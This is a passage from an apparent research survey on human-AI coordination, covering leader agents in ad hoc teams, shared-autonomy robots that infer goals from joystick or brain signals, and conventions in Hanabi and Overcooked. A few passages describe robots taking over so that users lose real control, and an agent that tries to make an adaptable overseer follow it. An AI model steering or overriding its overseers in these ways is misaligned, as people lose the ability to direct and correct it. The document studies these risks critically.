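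In a harder version, each follower could make only some of the recipes. The leader learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to see what happened. If the follower could make that dish, it typically picked up the matching ingredient after 12 steps, compared with 29 if it couldn't. When the leader's first choice didn't suit the follower, the leader changed it 61% of the time. Even then only 21% of these episodes succeeded, but none succeeded without a change.

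Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play with the leading agent. They completed 79.6% of episodes with it and 52.0% with the strongest rival agent. These success rates don't measure how often people followed the leading agent.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, rewarded an agent during training for moves that made its team behave more like high-scoring teams. They tested it in Overcooked with partners run by GPT-5-mini, a language model prompted to act agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. It averaged 186.9 points, against 158.6 for the best rival. In a study with 30 people, some of whom played in pairs alongside it, the agent scored significantly higher than both rivals in two of six settings. The agents differed in other parts of their training, so the steering reward may not account for all of the gain.

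In both studies, the researchers set out to improve the AI that leads, but an overseer needs an AI that follows. The followers that Biswas and colleagues trained are encouraging because they learned to wait until their partner's choice was clear. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests language models as ad hoc teammates, but the models can talk to each other in ordinary language, so the results don't isolate the influence of actions.

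### When the leader misjudges the response

All of these plans rely on the leader knowing how its teammate responds. A small error may do little harm. In the three-by-three game, if the leader follows the best path for a memory of one but the teammate remembers three moves, the total loss is 99 points, compared with 95 for the best path for a memory of three. The error is more serious if the teammate doesn't adapt at all, because every round in which the leader persists with action 3 earns 0 points instead of 25.

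A leader can also underestimate its partner. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) describes two agents on a grid that can each collect 15 points alone, or 40 between them if they meet in another cell. If each assumes the other will go for its own 15, both do so and the team gets 30. Adding more levels of reasoning about each other doesn't help if the lowest level is an agent that ignores its partner. The paper's remedy is to replace that agent with one that learns from the team's reward and can discover by trial and error that meeting earns more.

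In larger teams, a mistake can be irreversible. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) gives an example with four agents, where the leader mistakes the second agent for a simple follower, when it is also trying to lead. Their first moves don't fit together, and the other two agents fall into a cycle in which the team scores 1 and 6 points in alternate rounds. Neither leader can break the cycle, so the team averages 3.5 points per round instead of 20.

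Agmon, Barrett and Stone use the term "points of no return" for situations in which such a mistake becomes permanent. Their algorithm weights the long-run payoff of each move by the probability of each type of teammate. If the second agent in the example has an 80% chance of being a leader, one first move is worth 16.7 points per round in the long run and the other is worth 6.8. They also tested 10 million random games with four agents and three actions each. A wrong assumption about a teammate's type worsened the long-run result in 88 to 73,932 games, depending on which type the leader mistook for which. The algorithm reduced the highest count for any true type to 16,829. Points of no return are rare in random games because the leader can usually reach almost any joint action, but real tasks may offer fewer ways to recover.

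No leader can prepare for every possible response. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that, in games where two players must coordinate repeatedly, every learning algorithm has some adaptive partners with which it may fail to cooperate. A leader therefore has to know something about how its partner adapts, or the partner's designers have to make it adapt in a way others can predict.

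## How shared-autonomy robots act on thin human input

A leader has to know how its partner will respond, and the designers of shared-autonomy robots decide that response in advance. A joystick gives only a direction and a speed at each moment, but a robot arm with seven joints needs a command for each one. The robot supplies the rest by guessing what the person wants to reach.

### From joystick to movement

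Most systems repeat four steps throughout the movement. The robot reads the person's command, infers the goal, plans its next move towards that goal, and combines that move with the command.

To infer the goal, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people take fairly efficient paths. The robot has a list of possible goals, and it scores each goal G as follows:

Pr(G | path so far) ∝ Pr(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + C(best path from here to G) − C(best path from the start to G)])

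C is the cost of a path, such as its length. The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour the person would have made if G were the goal, and a larger detour makes G less likely. Pr(G) is the probability the robot assigned to G before the person touched the joystick. The formula applies the noisy-rational model to whole paths.

The robot then plans a path to the most likely goal. Many planning programs use random sampling, so they produce a different path each time for the same problem. Dragan and Srinivasa recommend programs that solve similar tasks in similar ways, because people need to see from the robot's motion whether it is heading for the right object.

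In the last step, the robot blends the person's command U with its own planned move P:

movement = (1 − α) U + α P

At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. Many older methods are special cases of this rule. For example, α jumps to 1 in a system that completes the grasp by itself once the hand is close enough. In other systems that Farhadi and colleagues describe, the person and the robot take turns, or the person positions the hand while the robot controls its angle and grip.

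### Two objects side by side

Suppose a person wants a robot to pick up a glass that stands 12 cm ahead of the gripper and 5 cm to the right. A mug stands 12 cm ahead and 5 cm to the left, so both are 13 cm away. The robot initially assigns them equal probability, and each extra centimetre of detour makes a goal less likely by a factor of about 2.7.

The person begins by pushing straight ahead, which doesn't indicate which object they want, but their hand is a little unsteady and the gripper drifts left. When the gripper is 6 cm ahead of its starting point and 1 cm to the left, the mug is 7.2 cm away and the glass is 8.5 cm away. The robot now estimates a 78% probability that the person wants the mug.

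How strongly the robot acts on this estimate depends on α. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, base α on a simple measure of confidence:

c = max(0, 1 − *d*/D)

Here *d* is the distance to the predicted object and D is a fixed range. This measure rises as the gripper approaches any object, even if the evidence doesn't favour one object over another. With D = 20 cm, c passes 0.5 after the gripper has moved 3.3 cm straight ahead. If the robot takes over at that point, the slightest drift will decide which of two equally likely objects it picks.

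*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a robot trained to give the person more control when it could head for either of two goals or pass an obstacle on either side. The drawback is that the person gets less help while the goal is unclear.

Javdani and colleagues let the robot help before it knows the goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, the robot works out what each possible move *a* would cost for every goal on its list, and weights these costs by the goals' probabilities:

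average cost of *a* = Σ *b*(*g*) Q(*g*, *a*)

The belief *b*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g*, and Q(*g*, *a*) is the total cost of making move *a* and then taking the best route to *g*, including a penalty for departing from the person's command. The robot looks for moves that lower the average cost, so in practice it adds its help to the command instead of replacing part of it.

In the example, both objects lie ahead, so the robot helps move the gripper forward from the start. While the objects are equally likely to be the target, the sideways parts of its help cancel out. If the gripper ends up exactly halfway between the mug and the glass, all the help cancels out and the person has to choose.

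Hindsight optimisation simplifies planning by having the robot assume it will learn the true goal right after its next move. The robot therefore never asks a question or makes a move just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues argue that this suits shared autonomy, since people already provide input continuously and would probably find questions frustrating.

Suppose the person notices the drift to the left and pushes the joystick fully to the right. The table gives the gripper's speed before the push changes the robot's estimate. The speeds are for a robot that would move, or add help, at full speed if it were certain of the goal.

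| Robot | Sideways speed | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| No help (α = 0) | 100% to the right | 0% |
| Cautious blending (α = 0.4) | 38% to the right | 33% |
| Strong blending (α = 0.8) | 24% to the left | 67% |
| Full takeover (α = 1) | 55% to the left | 83% |
| Hindsight optimisation | 72% to the right | 80% |

With strong blending, the gripper keeps moving left even though the person is pushing right as hard as they can. If the robot infers the person's goal from the gripper's position, its own movement towards the mug then makes the mug seem a more likely goal. A robot using hindsight optimisation also pulls left, but only half as hard as one that has settled on the mug, and the person can easily overrule it.

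### Faster help that people liked less

Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, measured the effect of helping too early. Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own arm in front of a sensor, and had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the trials, the researchers told the robot the goal. In the other half, the robot headed for the nearer object until the student's arm was clearly closer to the farther one. A cautious mode increased the robot's share of control, α, with its confidence but never gave it full control. An eager mode took over as soon as the robot's confidence passed a threshold.

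A task took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong guesses added 30 seconds, and objects that were hard to reach added 23. The eager mode was faster for every student when the object was hard to reach and the guess was right, but much slower when the guess was wrong. Overall, it took 19 seconds longer, but that average is a poor guide to normal use because the researchers made the robot guess wrong half the time. Dragan and colleagues estimate that eager help saves time overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time, though with only eight students this estimate is not very precise.

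The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. But on easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, half preferred the cautious mode, some even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Students who had seen the robot make a mistake no longer trusted the eager mode, and they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the user's preferences.

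Hindsight optimisation produced a sharper conflict between speed and preference. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with blending and once with hindsight optimisation. Both systems inferred the goal in the same way. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster and needed significantly less input. But when participants rated how much they would like to use each system, hindsight optimisation averaged 4.1 out of 7 and blending 4.9. When they compared the two directly, from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant with only ten people, but there was no sign that they preferred the faster system.

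One participant became faster with practice but disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". Those who preferred hindsight optimisation had often changed how they steered. They let the robot move mostly on its own and pushed only to direct it to the right object. One never used one of the three directions, because all the objects lay that way and the robot was already going there. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help.

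A larger study found a similar split. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had 18 people move two objects onto pedestals with a joystick-controlled arm. Participants needed much less input when the robot knew where everything was and helped them than when they worked without help, but they were divided almost evenly over which system they liked best. Three preferred to work without help in every task of the study.

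### Movements that are easier to read

People can make a robot's guess more accurate by moving in a way that separates the possible goals. If the person in the example steers straight at the glass for 5 cm, the robot gives the glass a probability of 89%. If they instead move 5 cm diagonally, ending 3 cm to the right and 4 cm ahead, the probability is 96%. The detour lengthens the whole path by only a quarter of a centimetre.

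Dragan and colleagues trained four people to make their goal clearer through their movements by showing them which goal the robot predicted and with what probability. They scored each movement from −1 (the robot confidently predicted the wrong goal) to 1 (it confidently predicted the right one). Training raised the average from 0.19 to 0.27. All four understood that they should exaggerate to one side, but the robot's arm was built differently from theirs and didn't reproduce the movement well. Four other people steered a simulated arm with human proportions, and their average rose from 0.21 to 0.42. A poor match between the person's body and the robot's can therefore hide information that the person is trying to give.

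### Showing the robot's guess

A robot can also show the person what it has inferred. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this changes what people do. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a robot's movement towards one of three objects and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. They let it continue more often when they could see the probability that the robot gave to each object. Ten other people controlled a real robot arm with a gamepad and gave significantly less input when a screen showed these probabilities. The robot inferred the goal the same way with and without the display, so the difference came from the people.

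Hoegerman and colleagues report that people who could see the robot's guess on a display were more likely to step in when it was wrong and to let go when it was right. A push therefore means something different when the person can see the guess. Suppose a fork and a spoon lie in the same direction, the robot gives the fork an 80% probability, and the person pushes towards both. If the person can't see the guess, the push fits both equally well, and the fork stays at 80%. If they can see it, the push is evidence for the spoon, because someone who wanted the fork would have little reason to push when the robot was already going there.

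The researchers built this into the robot's model of the person. In the usual model, a push costs the person effort in proportion to its size, whatever the goal:

cost of a push = change in distance to the goal + size of the push

In the new model, effort counts for more when the robot has already guessed the goal:

cost of a push = change in distance to the goal + *b*(goal) × size of the push

With moderate noise (β = 1) and a push of size 1, the new model lowers the fork's probability from 80% to 69%. If the person lets go of the gamepad, the probabilities stay the same but the robot gradually takes more control.

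Twelve people tested the new model on three kitchen tasks, such as taking a can of soda to a mug and putting it back. They gave significantly fewer inputs than with the original model and rated the robot higher at predicting their goals. Because the robot shows its guess, a person can consent to it by not pushing. But the robot can't distinguish consent from distraction, so a person who has looked away also hands over control.

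### When the goal is not on the list

All of these methods choose among goals already on the robot's list. Belsare and colleagues tested what happens when the right goal is missing. Participants had to reach between two objects and grasp a third one behind them, but the robot's list contained only the two in front. They also did the task without help, and with a robot that built its own list from its wrist camera's images. The table shows the participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

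| | No help | Help, target missing from the list | Help, list built from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot recognised the task | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| I felt in control | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| The robot was quick | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| The robot was trustworthy | 4.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| The task was frustrating | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

When the robot's list of objects left out the target, its help was worse than no help, and none of the 18 participants preferred it. The robot's confidence that a person wanted a listed object depended on how close the object was (weighted 0.7) and whether the person was pushing towards it (weighted 0.3). Since the target stood close to both listed objects, the robot was always confident that the person wanted one of them. When a participant pushed away from one, the robot switched to the other. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!"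 People could reach the target only because Belsare and colleagues had capped the robot's share of control, α, at 0.8, so at least a fifth of each person's command always got through.

In this task the robot interpreted corrections as new goals. A push to the right could mean "I want the object on the right" or "stop pulling me to the left", but the robot could represent only the first meaning. The standard model makes this mistake more likely because it assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Aronson and Short (2024) found that people notice how a robot's help changes and deliberately adjust their control to it. In one of their studies, members of the public picked up a cup even though the robot steered them towards the wrong goals. Compensating like this may get people what they want, but it also misleads the robot about their goal. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that the same problem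 affects learning, because a robot that takes over with a wrong guess will learn from movements in which the person was resisting it.

The camera solved the problem in this experiment by adding the missing object to the robot's list of possible goals. But the list still held only objects to grasp and known places to put them, so if a person wanted to push a bottle aside, the robot could not choose that goal. Learning a user's habits over many sessions can also add goals, and a spoken correction could name the object directly.

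### Brain signals as input

Brain-computer interfaces are the extreme case of thin input. Farhadi and colleagues describe signals from muscles and the brain as noisy, low-bandwidth, and variable between people and within the same person. In the usual design, a decoder translates brain activity into the speed and direction of a robot's hand at every step, so decoding errors directly affect the hand's movement.

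Software that predicts the user's goal can correct some of these errors. *Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Johannes Lee and colleagues, 2025) used such software with EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that these copilots improved people's performance at picking up and putting down objects with a robot arm.

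Li and colleagues read the brain signal only once per task. They used recordings from the motor areas of monkeys that had reached towards targets in seven directions. A neural network estimated the direction from about a second of activity and was right in 91% of new trials, compared with 14% by chance. A simulated robot arm then had to pick up one of three cubes, each in a different one of the seven directions. A second network controlled the arm using two cameras, while the brain signal stayed fixed for the whole attempt.

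The second network had learned from 207 demonstrations. Each arrangement of cubes appeared with each cube as the target, so the network couldn't work out the target from the images alone. To check that the brain signal determined the choice, Li and colleagues replaced it in 30 scenes with a recording for a different direction. The arm never picked up the original cube. Sixteen of these scenes had another cube in the new direction. The arm went for that cube in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three.

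The format of the signal also mattered. When the arm received a label for one of the seven directions, it completed 91 of 132 grasps, or 69%. When it received the 128 numbers that the first network used to represent the brain activity, it completed 107, or 81%. This looks like a benefit of more information, but a further test on 102 of the scenes suggests otherwise:

| Signal passed to the arm | Grasps completed, out of 102 |
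|---|---|
| 128 numbers from the individual recording | 80 |
| 128 numbers averaged over all recordings with the same decoded direction | 83 |
| Label for one of seven directions | 70 |
| The same label, sent through the input used for the 128 numbers | 55 |

The averaged numbers worked as well as the full signal, although the only information they contain about the individual recording is its decoded direction, which is at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. The arm also never lifted a wrong cube with either the original label or the full signal. The richer format therefore helped the network carry out the grasp but gave it no more information about which cube to choose. Li and colleagues don't know whether the benefit comes from having more values or from representing neighbouring directions as similar. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In three comparisons on the same 30 scenes with different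 recordings, the arm completed 6, 2 and 2 more grasps with the full signal than with the label.

The brain area the signals came from made a larger difference, though this comparison comes from a single session with one monkey. Barriers in that session often kept the hand from starting straight towards the target. Signals from the premotor cortex, which represents where a reach will end, led to completed grasps 77% of the time. Signals recorded at the same time from the primary motor cortex, which follows the movement in progress, did so 53% of the time. A joystick has a similar weakness to the primary motor cortex signals, because it conveys the movement the person wants now, so a detour around an obstacle can look like a move towards another goal.

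NI-ACT does not yet show that a person could work this way. The monkeys weren't connected to the robot when they reached, so they couldn't see or correct its mistakes. If the network gets the direction wrong at the start, the error lasts for the whole attempt. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their method with continuous control, so they can't say whether it would save a user any effort.

### Success with little human influence

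Shared autonomy can work with little human input because the robot already has information about which goals are likely and how to reach them. The human signal only selects among these goals. In NI-ACT, an attempt could last about 23 seconds, but choosing one of three cubes took only 1.6 bits at the start. The demonstrations and cameras supplied the rest of the information. If the robot has no information about a goal, as in the task with the hidden third object, extra human input can't select it.

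Good knowledge of likely goals can even make the person's input irrelevant. Suppose someone wants the mug on 90% of mornings and the glass on the rest, and the robot reads their input correctly 80% of the time. If the input indicates the glass, Bayes' rule still gives the mug a probability of 69%. A robot that picks the most likely object after one input will therefore bring the mug every morning. It will be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a robot that follows the input, but it will fail every time the person wants the glass. Two signals for the glass, with independent errors, would raise its probability to 64% and change the robot's choice.

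Task scores alone don't reveal this loss of influence. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) warns that a robot arm may reach its target because the software dominated the movement, so performance can improve while the user's control declines. The article presents no new data, but it proposes experiments that keep the decoded brain signal the same and vary only the software's help. It also recommends recording how often users override the system and how much control they feel they have.

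However, users' feelings may be a poor guide to how much control they have. In the study with eight students, some followed the eager robot's motion without realising that they were no longer in control. Its movements seemed to be their own because it was doing what they wanted. Replacing the input, as Li and colleagues did with the monkeys' signals, tests control more directly. If the robot with the mug received the opposite input on any single morning, it would still bring the mug.

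## Conventions, and what happens when the partner is a stranger

A shared-autonomy robot can act on a small push because its designers have already listed the goals a push might indicate. Partners can also convey more with a limited signal by following a convention, which gives an action an agreed meaning it would not have on its own. A convention helps only if both partners know it, and a person who meets an unfamiliar AI cannot tell which conventions it has learned.

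### One hint in Hanabi

Researchers often study conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect game is worth 25. On their turn, players can use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, naming a colour or number and pointing out every matching card in their partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

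Suppose the red stack shows a 1 and Bob can see no other red cards. Alice points to one card in his hand and says it is red. Taken literally, the hint leaves nine possible cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be added to the stack, so if Bob played the card, it would fail with a probability of 7/9, or 78%. But if Alice and Bob have agreed that a colour hint means "play this card now", Bob knows the card is a 2. The literal hint leaves 2.28 bits of uncertainty about the card's number, and the convention removes all of it without another hint.

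Now suppose Alice is a stranger who hinted at red because she didn't want Bob to discard the only red 5. If Bob plays the card, the team loses a life and can never complete the red stack. The opposite misunderstanding does less harm. If Alice means "play this now" and Bob takes her literally, he will probably keep the card, and the team will have wasted a turn and a hint token.

### How badly strangers play together

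An agent's self-play score is its score with its training partners, and its cross-play score is its score with agents from separate training runs. The gap between the two shows how much the agent depends on private conventions. The table gives both scores for a standard training method. The Hanabi scores come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and cover four kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked and a task in which four agents must each walk to a different goal.

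| Task | Year | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, 2 players | 2025 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Hanabi, 3 players | 2025 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| Hanabi, 4 players | 2025 | 24.6 | 0.3 |
| Hanabi, 5 players | 2025 | 24.1 | 0.3 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 2026 | 253 | 187 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 2026 | 287 | 41 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 2026 | 158 | 32 |
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 2026 | 200 | 10 |
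| Four agents, four goals | 2026 | 990 | 77 |

These agents are all competent, but their conventions conflict. The four-goal task, for example, has 24 equally good ways to assign agents to goals, and agents that expect different assignments end up at the same goal.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents agents from settling on choices that the rules of the game leave open. In each training game, the program relabels everything interchangeable, separately for each player. Training then maximises

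E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))]

J is the pair's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ₁ and φ₂ are random relabellings that leave the rules unchanged. In the game with ten levers, an agent that always pulls the first lever is paired with a partner whose "first" lever could be any of the nine that pay 1 point. They match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both pull the tenth lever, they always get 0.9, so they learn to pull that one in training. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so other-play rules out codes such as "a red hint means play your oldest card".

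Forkel and colleagues use a small guessing game to show how this limits communication. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or lose 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also give up for 1 point. Agents that trained together use the light and earn 10. If one pair learned that "on" means cat and another that it means dog, Alice from one pair and Bob from the other lose 10. The light carries one bit about the animal between partners who trained together, but none between strangers who are equally likely to have learned either code. Other-play agents show the animal instead of using the light, which earns 7. If showing it takes 8 points, they earn 2.

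Other-play has other limits too. Designers have to know which features are interchangeable, and even then several incompatible policies may be equally good.

Forkel and colleagues got a similar result without giving the program a list of symmetries. During training, they rewarded agents for keeping their choices random, which discouraged the agents from committing to one of several equivalent options. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, a large reward for randomness raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. With five players, it raised the cross-play score from 0.32 to 21.27.

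These agents didn't need to give up much communication in Hanabi, because separate training runs arrived at compatible conventions. But the runs shared a training method, and agents trained with different amounts of randomness were almost perfectly compatible only if both amounts were high and close together. The method also fails in some tasks. When Alice loses 8 points for showing the animal, she learns to give up for 1 point instead, because Bob guesses too randomly during training to make showing it worthwhile. In a game called Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn the task.

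Removing arbitrary choices sometimes leaves the partners with nothing to coordinate on. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) have two agents each pick one of five cards, and the agents score a point if they pick the same one. Standard agents always match their training partner but match strangers only at the chance rate of one in five. Other-play agents match even their training partners only at the chance rate, because no card stands out.

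Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which parts of the image its partner is focusing on. They also train each agent to focus on relevant objects and to anticipate where its partner will look next. Two agents then look back and forth for seven steps before settling on a card. The agents matched in 87% of games with their training partners and 82% with strangers.

The method needs all three of its parts. Without the relabelling, agents made up private codes again. Without the training to focus on objects, they could see each other's attention but couldn't use it. In a version of Overcooked where only one cook knows the recipe, shared attention raised the cross-play score from 117 with other-play alone to 132. Benintendi and colleagues tested the method only with AI partners. A person would need some way to show the agent where they are looking, such as an eye tracker.

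### Reading moves by their literal content

Off-belief learning, from 2021, removes conventions by changing what an agent believes about its partner's past moves. A level-1 agent learns as if every past move had come from a partner who chooses at random among the legal moves. Such a partner has no reason to point to a 2 rather than a 5, so the agent learns essentially only which cards have that colour from a colour hint. It still plans as if both players will follow its own policy from now on.

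A level-2 agent learns as if the past moves had come from a level-1 agent. Level-1 agents tend to hint at cards that their partner can play, so the level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably playable. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Because each level starts from a fixed policy, separate training runs produce similar agents. The original level-4 agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. Wolski and colleagues found that other-play agents cooperate equally well when their code differs, but they leave open whether this also holds for off-belief learning.

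Agents score lower with the literal reading. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report self-play scores of 21.09 for level 1 and 24.16 for level 5. The higher levels mostly add the rule that Alice and Bob used, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level-5 agents play a card immediately after a colour hint, the literal probability of failure is 41.1% on average, but only 0.8% of these plays fail.

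When a level-1 partner gives a colour hint, level-5 agents still play a card in response, and 13.3% of those plays fail. The pair averages 19.33 points, less than two level-1 agents score together. Only about 1% of the level-1 agent's own plays after a colour hint fail. Agents from levels 2 to 5 work well with each other, scoring between about 22.8 and 23.8 points, probably because the higher levels mostly extend the conventions of the lower ones.

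Fukushima and Puphal also forbade level-5 agents from using the rule. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint, their score fell by only 2.0 points, because they played many of these cards a turn later. When they couldn't play cards known only by colour at all, the score fell by 5.8 points. The agents couldn't retrain to find a substitute, so these losses are upper limits on how much the convention adds to the score.

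### Training against varied partners

Developers can instead train an agent to cope with many conventions. In fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, they first train a collection of self-play agents and save copies from several stages of training. They then train a new agent to work with all of these copies, which range from unskilled to skilled. The new agent has to watch what its partner does and adapt, and it can't rely on the partner understanding any special meaning in its moves.

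Kang and colleagues found in May 2026 that such collections often miss important ways of doing a task. Their method, state blocking, creates partners that lose points for coming near a randomly chosen situation, such as standing at a certain spot in the kitchen. Each partner still has to finish the task, so it finds a different way to do it. The method gradually stops blocking situations that are essential, such as picking up a plate. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

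| Task | Fictitious co-play: self-play | Cross-play | State blocking: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 224 | 227 | 257 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 159 | 166 | 333 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 103 | 107 | 246 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 128 | 140 | 193 | 160 |
| Four agents, four goals | 987 | 236 | 982 | 957 |

Fictitious co-play makes agents compatible in Overcooked, but in every kitchen they score lower in self-play than agents given standard training. State blocking mostly avoids this loss. In Counter Circuit, though, its agents score 78 points more with their training partners than with strangers, so they still have some private habits.

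An agent that has trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow them, even into a bad convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, compare this to a new chef who joins a kitchen and never suggests a better way to divide the work. They add simulated training partners that can switch between some conventions but not all, so the agent has to find out what its partner can do. In tests where some conventions were better than others, also with simulated partners, their agents scored 10 to 50% higher than rival agents when the partner was adaptable and up to 5% lower when it was inflexible.

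The small loss comes from testing the partner. In a 20-round game, if the partner kept repeating the least valuable action, most rival agents copied it within one to three rounds, while Sriraman and colleagues' agent first tried other actions for three to six rounds. This could be a problem for an overseer who repeats an action to show what they want. The agent would first try to get them to switch by playing other actions, and an overseer who adapts easily might end up following the agent.

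*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that identifies its partner's strategy during play. It groups recorded games by type of strategy and predicts the partner's next action under each type. It gives more weight to the types that predicted correctly, but keeps some weight on the others in case the partner changes strategy. In an online study, the agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with people it had not played with before.

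Real-time tasks leave less time to watch a partner and adapt. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) divide the controls of a simulated moon lander. The agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters, and neither can override the other. The simulated training partners have human limitations. They take 140 to 190 milliseconds on average to react, need a pause after each new input, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

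These limits make the partners play more like people, though the difference is still clear. Twenty people who played alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for unlimited agents. An agent that learns to rely on six corrections per second needs more than a person can provide.

Agents that trained with the limited partners averaged 203.4 points with new partners of the same kind and 266.6 with other kinds. The increase is weak evidence about the method, because every agent scored lowest with the limited partners. When Simmons and colleagues compared the agents on the same unfamiliar partners, theirs did about as well as those trained with fictitious co-play and with another population-based method. No person has yet flown the lander with one of these agents, but the researchers plan a study with 100 participants.

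### From the early studies to tests with human partners

Early studies showed that an AI can score highly with other AIs and still cooperate badly with people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did badly with people in Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people playing, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained a new agent to play with that program. Two years later, Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play, which uses no human data in training, produced agents that worked well with people.

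Scores don't capture everything that people notice about a partner in Hanabi. In a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues, when the partner chose hints for what they implied, 41% of participants thought it was human, compared with 24% when it chose hints for their literal information. Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 that other-play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although the scores were similar.

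Of the training methods from 2026, only state blocking has results with human partners. Forty people played one-minute games of Overcooked with agents trained by several methods, without knowing which was which. The state-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens, bumped into people least often and received the highest ratings for smooth cooperation.

Testing every new agent with people is expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a standard Hanabi test with simulated human partners. These partners were first trained to imitate human games and then improved through practice, under a constraint that keeps their play human-like. They play better than partners trained only by imitation, and tests with them are cheap and reproducible.

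### Measuring conventions in people's games

A drop in score shows that partners relied on a convention, but not which one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure conventions from the moves themselves. For every card that someone plays in Hanabi, they calculate the literal probability of failure, as in the example with the red card. They then subtract the actual failure rate from the average of these probabilities:

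convention gap = average literal probability of failure − actual failure rate

If a partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, the gap is zero over many games. Fukushima and colleagues proved this and confirmed it with two million simulated plays. A positive gap therefore shows that the partner's choice of hints or other moves carried extra information. It doesn't prove that the players had agreed on anything, because a partner who just tends to point to playable cards also produces a gap.

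They applied the measure to 425 recent games between people on an online platform and to 2,040 games that Eger and colleagues had collected for a 2017 study. In the older games, people played with one of three AI partners. Two, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without aiming for a particular action.

| Who plays the card | Literal probability of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
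|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based AIs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three AI partners, but they failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. When they played a card right after a hint, they failed 31% of the time with Outer and 8% with the other two. They seem to have looked for an intention behind Outer's hints that wasn't there. Two participants made more than half of all the human plays, but the difference doesn't depend on them. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and actual failure rate with Full.

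The games between people are harder to compare with the rest. The online platform's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so its members probably use them more than casual players do.

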